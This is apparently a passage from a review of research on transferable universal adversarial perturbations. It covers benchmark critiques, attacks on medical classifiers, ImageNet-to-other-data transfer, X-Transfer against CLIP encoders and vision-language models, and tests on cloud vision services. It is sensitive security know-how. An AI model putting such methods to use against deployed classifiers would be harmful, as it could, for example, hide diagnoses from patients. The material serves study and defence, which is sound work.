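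One approach is to transform the picture at random, for example by resizing or shifting it, before each gradient step, so that the perturbation cannot depend on exact details of how the surrogate processes it. The benchmark's baseline is an iterative attack with momentum, in which each step keeps part of the direction of earlier steps. Random resizing and padding raised its success rate from 37.4% to 57.1% on Inception-v3 and from 14.5% to 27.5% on ViT. The strongest recent method of this kind, OPS, reached 90.6% on ViT with a single ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

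In another approach, the ensemble attack, the attacker combines the outputs or losses of several surrogate networks and looks for a perturbation that fools them all. Using four convolutional surrogates instead of one raised the baseline's average success rate on four transformers from 22.8% to 54.4%. Some ensembles use CLIP models instead of networks trained on ImageNet.

These figures are for per-image perturbations with a budget of 16/255. A universal pattern already has to work on many images, so it may gain less from further variety, but the benchmark does not show whether this is true.

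### A loss on the first layer

In *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models*, Hashemi, Bär and colleagues (2021) began their work on universal patterns by comparing how networks process images. They fed the ImageNet validation images to VGG-16 and three other networks, averaged the feature maps in each layer, and measured their structural similarity, where 1 means identical. In the first layer, VGG-16 had a similarity of 0.94 with VGG-19, 0.58 with ResNet-18 and 0.57 with ResNet-152. By the sixth layer, the figures were 0.60, 0.00 and 0.01. Early layers detect simple features such as edges, which nearly every network needs, so a pattern that disturbs the first layer of one network might disturb it in others.

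The researchers therefore trained a network to turn random numbers into a universal pattern *v*, using an objective with two parts:

maximise α · (classification error on *x* + *v*) + (1 − α) · log ‖average first-layer activation on *x* + *v*‖

The error term pushes the surrogate towards wrong answers, and the activation term floods its first layer.

On the networks used to make them, the patterns of Hashemi and colleagues fooled 93.4% of images on average with a budget of 10/255. The earlier generative method GAP, on which they built, had reached 82.2%. On unseen networks the results depended heavily on the surrogate:

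| Surrogate | Target | Original algorithm | GAP | Hashemi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | 47.0% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 45.5% | 70.4% | 82.4% |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 73.1% | 79.1% | 86.7% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 63.4% | 30.3% | 36.3% |

With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, the new patterns averaged 81.5% over the three networks not used to make them (ResNet-18 was the third), a large improvement on the 2017 figures. But from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, the new method reached 36.3%, well below the 63.4% of the algorithm it was meant to replace.

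This reverses the 2017 advice on surrogates and shows that how well a surrogate works can depend on the attack method. With the original algorithm, the VGG networks were the best to attack from and ResNet-152 was among the worst, while here ResNet-152 is the best by a wide margin.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the first-layer term, because Hashemi and colleagues tested different weights α only on the surrogates themselves. Adding the first-layer term to the error term raised the average fooling rate there from 84.7% to 91.3%, mostly because VGG-19 rose from 71.9% to 93.8%. The first-layer term alone fooled just 7.0%. The full method seems to transfer better than GAP, by 6 to 16 points, but that comparison does not isolate the cause. All four networks are VGGs or ResNets trained on ImageNet, so the 81.5% covers a narrow group of targets.

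### Unequal comparisons in the benchmark of 2026

Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred transfer methods under the same conditions within each category. Several did not beat baselines that already existed when they appeared, although papers on transfer usually report that their new method beats older ones. The gradient method VMI-FGSM averages 52.7% over the benchmark's 13 models and defences, and ten of the 21 gradient methods listed after it score lower. One of these, AI-FGTM, scores 36.3%, below even the simple momentum attack at 38.3%.

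The benchmark attributes this mostly to the choice of methods for comparison. Some papers claimed progress for methods that transform the image by comparing them with methods that only adjust the gradient, although image transformations generally transfer better. Others left out strong earlier methods of the same kind. Many also tested perturbed images with floating-point pixel values, but an attacker usually has to save the image to a file, which rounds every value to a whole number.

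The ranking of methods also depends on the targets, so a paper's choice of targets can make either of two methods look better. Averaging the gradient over shifted copies of the picture did worse than random resizing on ViT (15.3% vs. 27.5%) but better against DiffPure, a defence that cleans pictures before classification (32.3% vs. 19.9%).

The benchmark's averages overstate transfer because they include ResNet-50, the surrogate, on which most attacks almost always succeed. Excluding it lowers the momentum attack's average from 38.3% to 33.1%. The benchmark also counts every wrong label as a success, including mistakes the target would have made without the attack. Against the adversarially trained network, weak and fairly strong attacks alike score around 40%, which suggests that most of that 40% is ordinary error.

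In targeted attacks, the general method L2T produces the attacker's chosen label 56.6% of the time on average, compared with 41.3% for Everywhere Attack, which was designed for targeted attacks. Both figures come from the same table, although the text calls Everywhere Attack state of the art and says that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better than general ones. L2T's success rate is only 41.5% on ViT and 0.2% on the adversarially trained network. A plain ensemble of four convolutional surrogates produced the chosen label less than 1% of the time on each of the four transformers.

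Transfer is real, although many claims of progress are inflated. The best untargeted methods of 2026 transfer from ResNet-50 to a transformer far more reliably than any method in the 2017 table transferred between convolutional networks, but they use a larger budget and compute a new perturbation for each image.

### Choosing surrogates by similarity

A defender who wants to know how exposed a model is has to choose surrogates to test it with. Cox and Bunzel propose choosing them by centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similarly two networks respond to the same pictures. For a layer in each network, one records the responses to a set of pictures and builds a table of how alike the responses are for every pair of pictures. If *K* and *L* are the tables for the two networks, then

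CKA(*K*, *L*) = HSIC(*K*, *L*) / √( HSIC(*K*, *K*) · HSIC(*L*, *L*) ),

where HSIC is a measure of statistical dependence. The score runs from 0 to 1, and networks that group pictures in the same way score high.

The proposal builds on *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025), which compared a large number of public convolutional networks. The similarity scores averaged 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and ranged from 0.32 to 0.57. A decision tree predicted the success of some kinds of transferred attack with over 90% accuracy. Klause and Bunzel caution that results varied across subsets of the data and that generalising them needs more research.

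Cox and Bunzel recommend more than two surrogates, preferably five or more. At least one should be similar to the defender's model, with a CKA of about 0.55 or higher, and at least one dissimilar, at about 0.35 or lower. Similar surrogates probably share many weaknesses with the defender's model, and dissimilar ones may reveal others. A regression would then turn the test results into an estimate of risk.

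The thresholds are hard to meet. Both lie two standard deviations from the average, so if the scores are roughly bell-shaped, only two or three in a hundred pairs of networks meet each one. Some defenders may find no public network that qualifies. The range also comes only from convolutional networks, and the paper suggests finding new thresholds for each domain.

A deeper limitation of similarity is that it is symmetric, while transfer is not. Between VGG-16 and ResNet-152, the patterns of Hashemi and colleagues succeeded 86.2% of the time in one direction and 36.3% in the other. Cox and Bunzel themselves cite Demontis and colleagues, who argue that transfer depends on the size of the target's gradients, how well the two models' gradients align, and how much the attacker's loss landscape varies. Only the alignment is the same in both directions, so a CKA score could at best stand in for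 that factor.

Despite the word "quantifying" in its title, the paper reports no experiment and derives no upper limit on the risk. A defender can use an estimate from a handful of surrogates to judge which of two models looks safer, but not to rule out an attacker who exceeds a given success rate.

### Can a finite set of surrogates say anything about an unknown target?

An attacker may be unable to predict whether a single adversarial picture will fool a model they have not seen. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, Katzir and Elovici (2021) trained a surrogate and 100 targets to read handwritten digits. All the models had the same architecture, data and training procedure but different random starting values, so the attacker lacked only the targets' parameters. They made 100 adversarial versions of each of 1,000 digits and counted how many targets each version fooled.

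Success depended much more on the digit than on the perturbation. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.02 among versions of the same digit and 0.18 over all versions of all digits. Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker cannot practically predict whether a given example will fool a given target. They argue that someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition would not accept even an 80% chance of success.

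That argument works for an attacker who gets one attempt and cannot choose the picture. Their test also put the attacker at a disadvantage, because the method leaves each example just across the surrogate's decision boundary, where a small difference in the target's boundary is enough to undo it. An attacker who used the whole budget would have more margin. An attacker who can choose the picture can also benefit if some pictures transfer much more often than others.

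Still, a transfer attack gives no warning of failure, and *Contract And Conquer* (2026) stresses that such attacks come with no guarantee of success.

Claims about most targets are easier to support because they are statistical. If a share *p* of all relevant networks resists a pattern, the chance that *m* randomly drawn networks include no resistant one is (1 − *p*)^*m*. If a pattern works on all *m*, one can rule out, with 95% confidence, any *p* above 1 − 0.05^(1/*m*). The VGG-19 pattern fooled each of the other five networks on more than half the images. With *m* = 5 the limit is 45%, so nearly half of all such networks might still resist it. With 60 networks and no failures, the limit would be about 5%.

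Even those limits are generous, because they assume that the researchers drew the networks at random from the relevant population and fixed the pattern beforehand. The 2017 researchers picked VGG-19 out of six networks after seeing the results, and one of its five targets was the very similar VGG-16. The sample also came entirely from public networks trained on ImageNet. Adding more of these would narrow the estimate for that population, but would not show how well the pattern transfers to a company's model trained on different pictures and labels.

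Defenders who test their model with patterns made on surrogates need only one that fools it to know the model is vulnerable, even if patterns from other surrogates fail. But if they try five surrogates and all fail, they know only that those five, with the methods they tried, were not enough.

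## Evidence on data other than ImageNet

Almost all the success rates reported so far come from ImageNet. The surrogate and target models are both trained on ImageNet, and researchers compute the attack on some ImageNet photographs and test it on others. The dataset-scope critique is that the attacks may succeed because of this shared data. Networks trained on the same photographs to recognize the same 1,000 classes have probably learned many of the same visual cues. A pattern that disrupts those cues might have no effect on a network trained to read X-rays.

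Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) argue in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* that most earlier research on transfer assumes the attacker has the target's training data, which the owner of a deployed model is unlikely to reveal. The original claim, by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, was about breaking a classifier on "most natural images". That category is broader than ImageNet and would include holiday photographs, but not retinal scans.

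Three kinds of experiment address the critique, and each answers a different question:

| Experiment | Attack made with | Target learned from | What success would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within another dataset | Pictures and models from that dataset | The same dataset | The weakness is not peculiar to ImageNet |
| From ImageNet to another dataset | ImageNet pictures and models | The other dataset | An attacker does not need the target's data |
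| One pattern on many datasets | Several encoders of one family | Large web collections | One pattern works on many kinds of picture, at least for that family |

To test the critique directly, a study must make the pattern on ImageNet and apply it to a different dataset. A pattern made and tested on X-rays could work perfectly and still be useless to an attacker who has no X-rays.

### Patterns made and tested on medical images

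In *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021) made universal perturbations for three diagnostic tasks. They took seven network designs already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them (trained them further) on medical images. On clean test images, the fine-tuned networks averaged 87.3% accuracy for skin lesions, 95.8% for retinal scans and 98.4% for chest X-rays.

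The budget is a percentage of the average picture's largest pixel value, which works out to between 9.5/255 and 15/255. The table's last column is an estimate of what the fooling rate would be if the pattern made the classifier give the same answer for every image.

| Task | Classes | Test images | Budget | Fooling rate on the seven networks | Rate for a constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
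| Skin lesions | 7 | 3,015 | 9.5/255 | 82.9–90.3% | 33–99%, depending on the answer |
| Retinal scans | 4 | 3,360 | 15/255 | 72.3–74.9% | About 75% |
| Chest X-rays | 2 | 540 | 10/255 | 49.3–79.8% | About 50% |

Random noise of the same size fooled the classifiers on at most 15.2% of the images in each of the three tasks, so universal perturbations also exist for images outside ImageNet.

The three fooling rates are hard to compare. The retinal test set has four classes of equal size, so an attack that made the classifier always name the same disease would change about three answers in four. The measured rate was almost exactly that, and Inception-v3 assigned most scans to a single disease. The skin set is unbalanced, with ordinary moles in two thirds of its pictures. A pattern that made the classifier label every picture as a rare lesion would therefore have a fooling rate above 90%, while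 one that made it label every picture as a mole would have a rate of about 33%.

Of the seven networks tested on chest X-rays, VGG-16 and VGG-19 had the lowest fooling rates, but under attack they still missed most of the pneumonia, which would be enough for someone who wanted to hide a diagnosis. Both networks classified most images as normal, and their fooling rates stayed near 50% because half of the test images really were normal.

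In all of these tests, Hirano and colleagues computed the pattern on the same network they attacked, with access to its training data. Koga and Takemoto (2021), in *Simple black-box universal adversarial attacks on medical image classification*, describe a related method that needs only the classifier's outputs, not its parameters. It tries changes to a universal pattern and keeps those that help. The method uses a fairly small set of images and can aim for either a chosen diagnosis or any error. Because it builds the pattern by querying the target, it does not test whether the pattern transfers to other networks.

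### Making a medical pattern from ordinary photographs

In *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) doubted that hospitals protect their classifiers by keeping scans private, because most medical networks start as networks trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuned networks tend to stay close to the ones they started from, so they may react to ordinary photographs and to scans in similar ways.

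They tested the idea on the same three tasks, using patterns computed from 100,000 photographs from either ImageNet or Open Images, another public collection. These patterns fooled Inception-v3 on about 80% of skin images and about 50% of chest X-rays when the pattern's overall length was 4% of an average image's, about the same proportion as in the 2016 experiments. On retinal scans, with perturbations limited to about 20/255, the fooling rate was about 60% for patterns from ImageNet and about 40% for those from Open Images. Patterns made from medical images had higher fooling rates in each task, with smaller perturbations.

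Aiming for a particular diagnosis often worked too. Most targeted patterns made from photographs produced the chosen label on more than 90% of images, about as often as patterns made from scans. On ResNet-50, however, a pattern aimed at "melanoma" succeeded on only about 10% of skin images, no better than random noise. Patterns aimed at "pneumonia" produced that label on 60–80% of images, but half the test images would have received it without them.

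To test whether ImageNet pretraining explained the vulnerability, Minagi and colleagues trained Inception-v3 on each medical dataset from random parameters. Patterns made from photographs were then less effective but still worked. Training from scratch barely changed clean accuracy on retinal scans and X-rays, but lowered it from 87.7% to 79.2% on skin lesions. A developer with few images may therefore be unwilling to give up ImageNet pretraining.

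This complicates the critique, because a classifier fine-tuned for another dataset can retain some of what it learned from ImageNet. But the attacker in these experiments lacked only the scans. Minagi and colleagues computed each pattern on the fine-tuned network itself, whereas an outsider would normally have only the public network it was fine-tuned from. All three medical studies also come from Takemoto's group at the Kyushu Institute of Technology, and at least the first two described here use the same three image collections, so they are weaker evidence than three independent studies would be.

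### From ImageNet to birds, cars and house numbers

In *Beyond ImageNet Attack* (BIA), the attacker has only ImageNet and some public networks trained on it. The attacker cannot query the target or access its parameters or data. BIA is a generator attack, so it is not image-agnostic.

An attack that tries to push the surrogate towards a wrong ImageNet label may depend on details that matter only for ImageNet's classes. BIA ignores the labels. If *f*ᴸ(*x*) is the surrogate's response to picture *x* at a middle layer *L*, and *x*′ is the picture that the generator returns, training adjusts the generator to

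minimise the average of cos( *f*ᴸ(*x*′), *f*ᴸ(*x*) ), with every pixel value of *x*′ within 10 of the original.

The cosine is 1 when the two responses point in the same direction and falls as they diverge. The generator learns to lower it by disrupting whatever the surrogate detects in a picture. The attack should transfer if networks for birds or cars detect much the same things. Hashemi and colleagues attacked the first layer for a similar reason.

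The best layer to attack varied with the target, which supports this reasoning. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, attacking an early layer worked best against classifiers for simple datasets with broad classes, and attacking a middle layer worked best against classifiers for birds, cars and aircraft. Attacking a late layer transferred best to other ImageNet networks. Features seem to be shared across datasets in early layers and specific to one dataset in late layers.

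Zhang and colleagues also tried two additions. The first randomly changes the brightness and contrast of the training pictures, because datasets differ in both. For example, pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN, a set of house-number pictures. Ordinary distortions such as cropping and flipping did not have the same benefit, and with VGG-19 they made the attack on birds, cars and aircraft slightly less effective. The second addition averages the surrogate's feature maps to find the parts of the picture that most of them respond to, then concentrates the attack there.

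Zhang and colleagues trained generators against four ImageNet networks (VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-169) and tested the generators on seven other datasets. The figures below are averages over the four ImageNet networks and, for birds, cars and aircraft, also over three target networks. BIA includes the random changes of brightness and contrast. The earlier method is the one Zhang and colleagues identify as the strongest competitor for each group of datasets. For the first four datasets it is CDA, another generator attack, and for the last three it is SSP, which attacks features one picture at a time.

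| Target data | Classes | Clean accuracy | Under the earlier method | Under BIA | Relative drop under BIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of objects) | 10 | 93.8% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 37% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures of objects) | 100 | 74.3% | 39.6% | 27.7% | 63% |
| STL-10 (larger pictures of objects) | 10 | 77.6% | 70.8% | 68.2% | 12% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 96.0% | 90.4% | 85.9% | 11% |
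| Birds | 200 | 86.9% | 59.9% | 38.2% | 56% |
| Cars | 196 | 93.6% | 68.7% | 45.0% | 52% |
| Aircraft | 100 | 92.1% | 58.4% | 34.8% | 62% |

An attacker with only ImageNet can do serious damage to an aircraft classifier but very little to one that reads house numbers. Part of the difference probably comes from the number of classes. A small disturbance can change the answer when the classifier must choose among 200 similar kinds of bird, but a disturbance to an image of a 7 has to be large enough that it no longer looks like a 7.

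The targets' starting parameters may also matter. Developers of bird or car classifiers commonly start from ImageNet networks. If these targets did too, the medical experiments with random starting parameters suggest that part of the transfer comes from starting with ImageNet parameters. The table cannot separate this effect from those of the number of classes and picture size (448 by 448 pixels for the birds, cars and aircraft, and 96 by 96 or less for the rest).

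Even on data other than ImageNet, the attack's success varies widely with the target network's architecture, which the averages don't show. With the DenseNet-169 generator, BIA cut accuracy on aircraft to 3.8% when the target was built on ResNet-50, but only to 34.2% when it was built on SENet-154.

BIA outperformed earlier methods, but by uneven margins. On the four simpler datasets, it left accuracy 7.7 points lower than CDA did, though the gap shrinks to about 5 points without one poor CDA generator, the one trained against VGG-19. On birds, cars and aircraft, BIA's advantage over SSP was 23 points. On those same datasets, a plain iterative attack optimised for each picture against DenseNet-169 lowered average accuracy only from 90.9% to 84.1%, while the most basic version of BIA lowered it to 29.2%.

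### How much the shared dataset helps the attacker

*Beyond ImageNet Attack* also reports results for the same generators against other ImageNet networks, which allows an estimate of how much the attack benefits from sharing training data with its target. The DenseNet-169 generator cut the average accuracy of six other ImageNet networks from 73.9% to 7.9%, a relative drop of 89%. The relative drop was 69% on birds, cars and aircraft, and 26% on the four simpler datasets. For a generator trained against VGG-16, the corresponding drops were 72%, 52% and 33%.

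On this evidence, ImageNet scores overstate the danger to other classifiers, as the critique claims, but some danger remains. The degree of overstatement depends heavily on the target classifier's task.

Adding surrogates closes only part of the gap. When Zhang and colleagues trained a generator against all four ImageNet networks instead of VGG-16 alone, the SENet-154 target's accuracy on cars fell from 69.9% to 46.5%. On STL-10, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.9%. More ImageNet networks help the attacker where the attack already transfers, but they don't add a new source of data because they were all trained on the same images.

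ImageNet's breadth itself helps an attacker. A generator trained to fool a bird classifier, using only bird pictures, was barely more effective on CIFAR-10 than a weak per-image attack and left accuracy above 82%. It worked much better against ImageNet networks, and its best version halved their accuracy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an attacker needs a large and varied dataset, but this is hardly an obstacle because ImageNet is public.

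The Beyond ImageNet Attack (BIA) paper ends by warning owners that "your deployed model is not safe" even if they disclose nothing about it. That seems fair for a fine-grained classifier with a similar architecture, but the house-number classifiers still read about 86% of pictures correctly under attack. BIA is also a generator attack, so its results likely overstate what a universal perturbation would achieve.

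### One pattern on eight datasets

X-Transfer, the attack by Huang and colleagues, uses one fixed pattern. It targets CLIP models, which have one encoder for pictures and another for text. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and training brings a picture's embedding close to that of its caption. To classify a picture, one writes a phrase such as "an image of a cat" for each possible label and picks the phrase whose embedding is closest to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no training examples for the task. Changing the list of phrases lets the same picture encoder sort food, cars or traffic signs.

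That flexibility also helps the attacker. X-Transfer looks for a pattern *v*, with a budget of 12/255, that will

minimise the average of sim( *f*ᵢ(*x* + *v*), *f*ᵢ(*x*) ) over pictures *x* and surrogate encoders *f*ᵢ,

where sim measures how similar two embeddings are. Once the embedding has moved far enough from where it belongs, the closest phrase will probably be wrong whatever the list of labels. The attacker doesn't have to know the target's labels, which removes one of the obstacles that commercial services present. For a targeted attack, the objective instead brings the picture's embedding close to that of a description the attacker has written.

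Huang and colleagues collected up to 64 public surrogate encoders. Running all of them at every step would take too much compute, so X-Transfer uses at most a quarter of them at a time. It selects them with a multi-armed bandit method, which balances surrogates that have resisted the attack most so far against those it has rarely tried. Each step therefore updates the pattern mainly against surrogates it has not yet fooled.

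The number of surrogates matters more than how X-Transfer chooses them. With a pool of 16, choosing surrogates at random gave an average relative accuracy drop of 66.9%, compared with 69.2% for the full method. Going from one surrogate to 16 raised the drop from 48.4% to 69.2%. Further increases added less, with drops of 73.6% for 32 surrogates and 75.6% for 64.

The next table compares the 64-surrogate version of X-Transfer with two earlier universal attacks. Meta-UAP generated its pattern using three ordinary ImageNet classifiers, and C-PGC used one CLIP encoder. The figures are relative accuracy drops, averaged over nine target encoders that were not among X-Transfer's surrogates.

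| Pictures classified | Meta-UAP | C-PGC | X-Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 79.3% | 63.7% | 87.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.4% | 82.9% | 97.8% |
| Food | 46.0% | 51.3% | 80.1% |
| Traffic signs | 73.5% | 70.2% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet | 30.9% | 40.4% | 63.4% |
| Cars | 28.5% | 38.1% | 64.6% |
| STL-10 | 25.9% | 28.2% | 57.1% |
| Scenes (SUN397) | 28.4% | 37.9% | 65.0% |
| Average | 50.8% | 51.6% | 75.6% |

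X-Transfer is better on every dataset, by an average of 24 points. It computed its pattern on ImageNet photographs, but that can't explain the result, because ImageNet is among the harder datasets to attack. The choice of encoders matters more than the choice of pictures. Replacing ImageNet with COCO, another collection of photographs, lowered the average only from 69.2% to 65.4% in the 16-surrogate version.

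The CIFAR results are less alarming than they look. X-Transfer's pattern measures 224 by 224 pixels and CIFAR's pictures 32 by 32, so the researchers must have enlarged the pictures before adding it. The pattern can therefore include much finer detail than the original pictures, but an attacker who can submit only the small file could not add such detail. This may partly explain why BIA, tested at CIFAR's own size, caused a relative drop of only 37% on CIFAR-10.

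The traffic-sign figure is for general-purpose encoders that classify signs using written descriptions, not for driving systems. It is a relative drop, so it does not show how accurate the encoders were before the attack.

X-Transfer's errors are concentrated in a few labels, as were those of the early patterns on ImageNet. With the pattern added, one of OpenAI's encoders labelled 99.2% of CIFAR-100 pictures "ray" and 76.0% of traffic signs as a warning of snow or ice. It labelled food as cheese plates, grilled cheese sandwiches and cheesecake, and 30.7% of scenes as a cheese factory, though the pattern looks more like buildings to a person.

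Targeted patterns also worked well, with an average success rate of 80.4% over ten descriptions, though the rate ranged from 54.5% on cars to 100% on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues measured this by adding the attacker's description to each dataset's list of labels, which would not happen with a real classifier whose list is fixed.

### Whether nine CLIP encoders count as nine targets

The obvious objection to the 75.6% average is that all nine targets belong to the same family as the surrogates. They differ in size and architecture, but all learned to match pictures with text, and all were tested without being trained on the task. The dataset-scope critique could therefore apply here too, with web-scale collections of captioned pictures in place of ImageNet.

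The details of the experiment partly support this. Four of the nine targets shared a training dataset with at least one surrogate. Huang and colleagues also found that the patterns reflect the data the surrogates were trained on. Patterns made using encoders fine-tuned on satellite images looked like satellite images.

The other five targets are OpenAI's original encoders, trained on a dataset that none of the surrogates used. X-Transfer also did better than every earlier method on each of the nine targets, so the four targets that share training data with the surrogates do not account for its lead. The datasets may still overlap, since all of them come largely from the web.

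Meta-UAP provides better evidence against the objection, even though it is the weaker attack. Its single fixed pattern was made using a DenseNet, a VGG and a ResNet with ordinary ImageNet training, yet it transferred to CLIP encoders, which learned from different data and labels and in a different way. It is also a universal perturbation, which BIA is not. But CIFAR and traffic signs raise its average to 50.8%, and over the other five datasets the relative drop averages 32%. The lower figure is probably the fairest one here for an unchanged pattern on full-sized pictures when the surrogate and target share little.

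These results don't show what happens when a company fine-tunes an encoder for its own task. The medical results suggest that fine-tuning may leave much of the original weakness in place, but the attacker in those tests had the fine-tuned parameters. Huang and colleagues tested two fine-tuned CLIP encoders, but these are a special case because other researchers had fine-tuned them on attacked pictures to resist small perturbations. X-Transfer's pattern lowered the encoders' accuracy by only 13.4% and 6.6% in relative terms, although a visible patch made by the same method still caused drops of about 96%.

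### From encoders to models that answer questions

Many vision-language models use a CLIP encoder to process images and a language model to write the answer. Huang and colleagues tested the X-Transfer pattern on four open models of this kind. The figures below are relative drops in score on two image-captioning datasets and two visual question-answering datasets. VizWiz consists of questions that blind people asked about their own photographs.

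| Model | Image encoder | COCO captions | Flickr captions | OK-VQA questions | VizWiz questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3% | 46.8% | 28.3% | 41.7% |
| LLaVA | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6% | 24.7% | 31.5% | 40.3% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% | 25.7% | 17.6% | 4.0% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% | 52.8% | 53.7% | 67.3% |

The average is 38%, half the pattern's result on the encoders alone. On VizWiz, the pattern barely affected MiniGPT-4, and an older pattern made on a single ImageNet classifier did more harm (8.7%). Using more surrogates did not help either, as the 32-surrogate version reached only 6.8%.

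Models with the same type of encoder can react very differently. BLIP-2 lost 67.3% on the questions where MiniGPT-4 lost 4.0%, and OpenFlamingo lost far more than LLaVA on captions. Something after the encoder, or in how the picture is prepared, must make a large difference. The researchers had to double the pattern's width and height to fit MiniGPT-4's input of 448 by 448 pixels, but BLIP-2 also needed a stretched pattern and was affected the most. A defender therefore can't infer the risk to a finished product from tests on its encoder.

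In the targeted attacks on these models, the answers matched the attacker's text less closely than Huang and colleagues claim. They measured the match with BLEU-4, which counts shared runs of up to four words and gives identical texts a score of 100. For COCO captions, the 64-surrogate patterns scored between 11.3 and 17.8. Some answers may well have reflected the attacker's theme, but on average the models did not repeat the attacker's sentence.

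### Uses that these experiments do not cover

Of these studies, the medical ones come closest to a specialised use, but the researchers trained the networks themselves on public images. The seven datasets in *Beyond ImageNet Attack* and the eight classification datasets for X-Transfer are standard research collections. None of them covers face recognition, satellite surveys, baggage scans, identity documents or pictures that a moderation filter has to block.

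Satellite images appear only in the experiment on what X-Transfer's patterns look like. The closest result for faces is the test by Alecci and colleagues on telling men from women, but it used per-image attacks.

Extending the results to face recognition by analogy would be risky. A face recognition system typically compares the embeddings of two photographs and accepts them as the same person if the embeddings are close enough. A pattern that pushes embeddings away from their correct positions, as X-Transfer's does, could stop the system from recognising someone. But to impersonate a particular person, an attacker would have to move the embedding close to that person's, which is a targeted attack with much less room for error.

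## Tests against commercial services

Commercial services return several labels per image from a set that outsiders cannot list, so an attacker must first decide what counts as a wrong answer. The published success rates depend heavily on that decision.

### Scoring a list of labels

Mao and colleagues tested four cloud services: Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Aliyun (Alibaba's cloud) and Baidu Cloud. To score the answers, they first mapped each of their own classes to each service's labels, reading the service's responses to clean pictures and picking out by hand every label that fitted. The class "weapon", for example, might map to "gun" and "knife". They then set a confidence threshold for each service and ignored any label below it.

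In symbols, let *P* be the service's response, a set of labels *l* with confidences *s*. Let *M*_c be the labels that fit class *c*, and σ the threshold. Then

*c* matches *P* if *P* contains a label *l* in *M*_c with *s* > σ.

A perturbed picture counts as misclassified if the service's response no longer matches its original class, and as matched if the response matches the wrong class that the surrogate gave it. A service can return both classes for the same picture, so a picture can be matched without being misclassified.

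The researchers chose confidence thresholds to remove as many doubtful labels as possible without greatly reducing accuracy on clean pictures. They used 50% for Google and AWS, which mostly return labels with high confidence, and 10% for Aliyun and Baidu, which return many labels with low confidence.

These choices can make an attack look more or less successful than it is. Suppose a service returns "knife" with 55% confidence for a clean picture and 48% for the perturbed one. With a threshold of 50%, that counts as a misclassification, even though "knife" is still in the list and a customer who acts on anything above 40% would notice no difference. A mapping that leaves out an acceptable label makes the misclassification rate too high, and one that includes an overly broad label, such as "sports" for a baseball, makes it too low. Mao and colleagues built the mapping from responses to clean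 pictures, so it could lack an acceptable label that a service returned only for perturbed ones. They argue that the remaining bias is small.

### 180 attack settings on four cloud services

Mao and colleagues' main test used 200 photographs, 20 from each of ten ImageNet classes. They combined different surrogates and attack methods into 180 settings and applied each setting to every photograph, which gave 36,000 perturbed images. They did the same with 200 photographs of faces, where the task was to tell men from women, which Google's service did not offer.

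Most of the surrogates were ResNets of three depths. Some started from ImageNet parameters and others from random ones, and they were trained on unmodified, distorted or adversarial images. The nine attack methods included the original universal algorithm. The limit on the perturbation was 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 25/255, which is two and a half times the limit in the 2016 experiments. Mao and colleagues meant it to be the largest change that people would not notice, but they concede that some of the noise was visible and call the study a stress test.

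The first two columns of results below are averages over all settings with ResNet surrogates. The last column comes from a separate test with random noise.

| Service | Threshold | Misclassified | Matched | Misclassified under selected random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 50% | 23.2% | 10.0% | 39.1% |
| Baidu | 10% | 19.3% | 2.9% | 36.7% |
| AWS | 50% | 7.1% | 3.8% | 16.5% |
| Aliyun | 10% | 6.4% | 9.7% | 25.4% |

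Mao and colleagues advise against ranking the services by these figures, because they cover only ten classes and rely on a mapping made by hand. The order also changes with the measure. Aliyun lost the original class least often but returned the surrogate's wrong class more than three times as often as Baidu. Aliyun must have returned both classes for at least 3% of the pictures.

To compare attack methods, the researchers fitted a regression that estimates how much each choice changes the misclassification rate, with the universal perturbation as the baseline. Two single-step attacks, which move every pixel once along the surrogate's gradient, had rates 7.3 and 7.8 points higher. DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that alters a picture's label, was 5.0 points lower, and two other methods that keep the change small were almost as far below the baseline. The remaining three methods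 were within 0.3 points of it. These differences imply an average rate of about 14% for the universal perturbation across the four services, the same as the average for all nine methods.

The universal perturbation was less effective on faces. The regression implies that when it was applied, the services labelled about 3% of women as men and about 4% of men as women, rates no higher than with DeepFool.

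### How much of the error came from the attack

The misclassification rates that Mao and colleagues report include mistakes that the services would have made without the attack. The researchers plot accuracy on clean pictures against the threshold but do not subtract those mistakes, so the 23.2% for Google is not an attack success rate.

The weakest attacks give a rough upper limit on the services' error rate for clean pictures. DeepFool and the two similar methods barely change a picture, and the services still misclassified about 9% of the results on average. The universal perturbation's error rate was 14%, so it added between about 5 and 14 points, depending on how many mistakes the services make on clean pictures. The attack was therefore much weaker on these services than on the ImageNet networks of 2016, where a smaller perturbation made for one network changed another network's label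 on about half the images.

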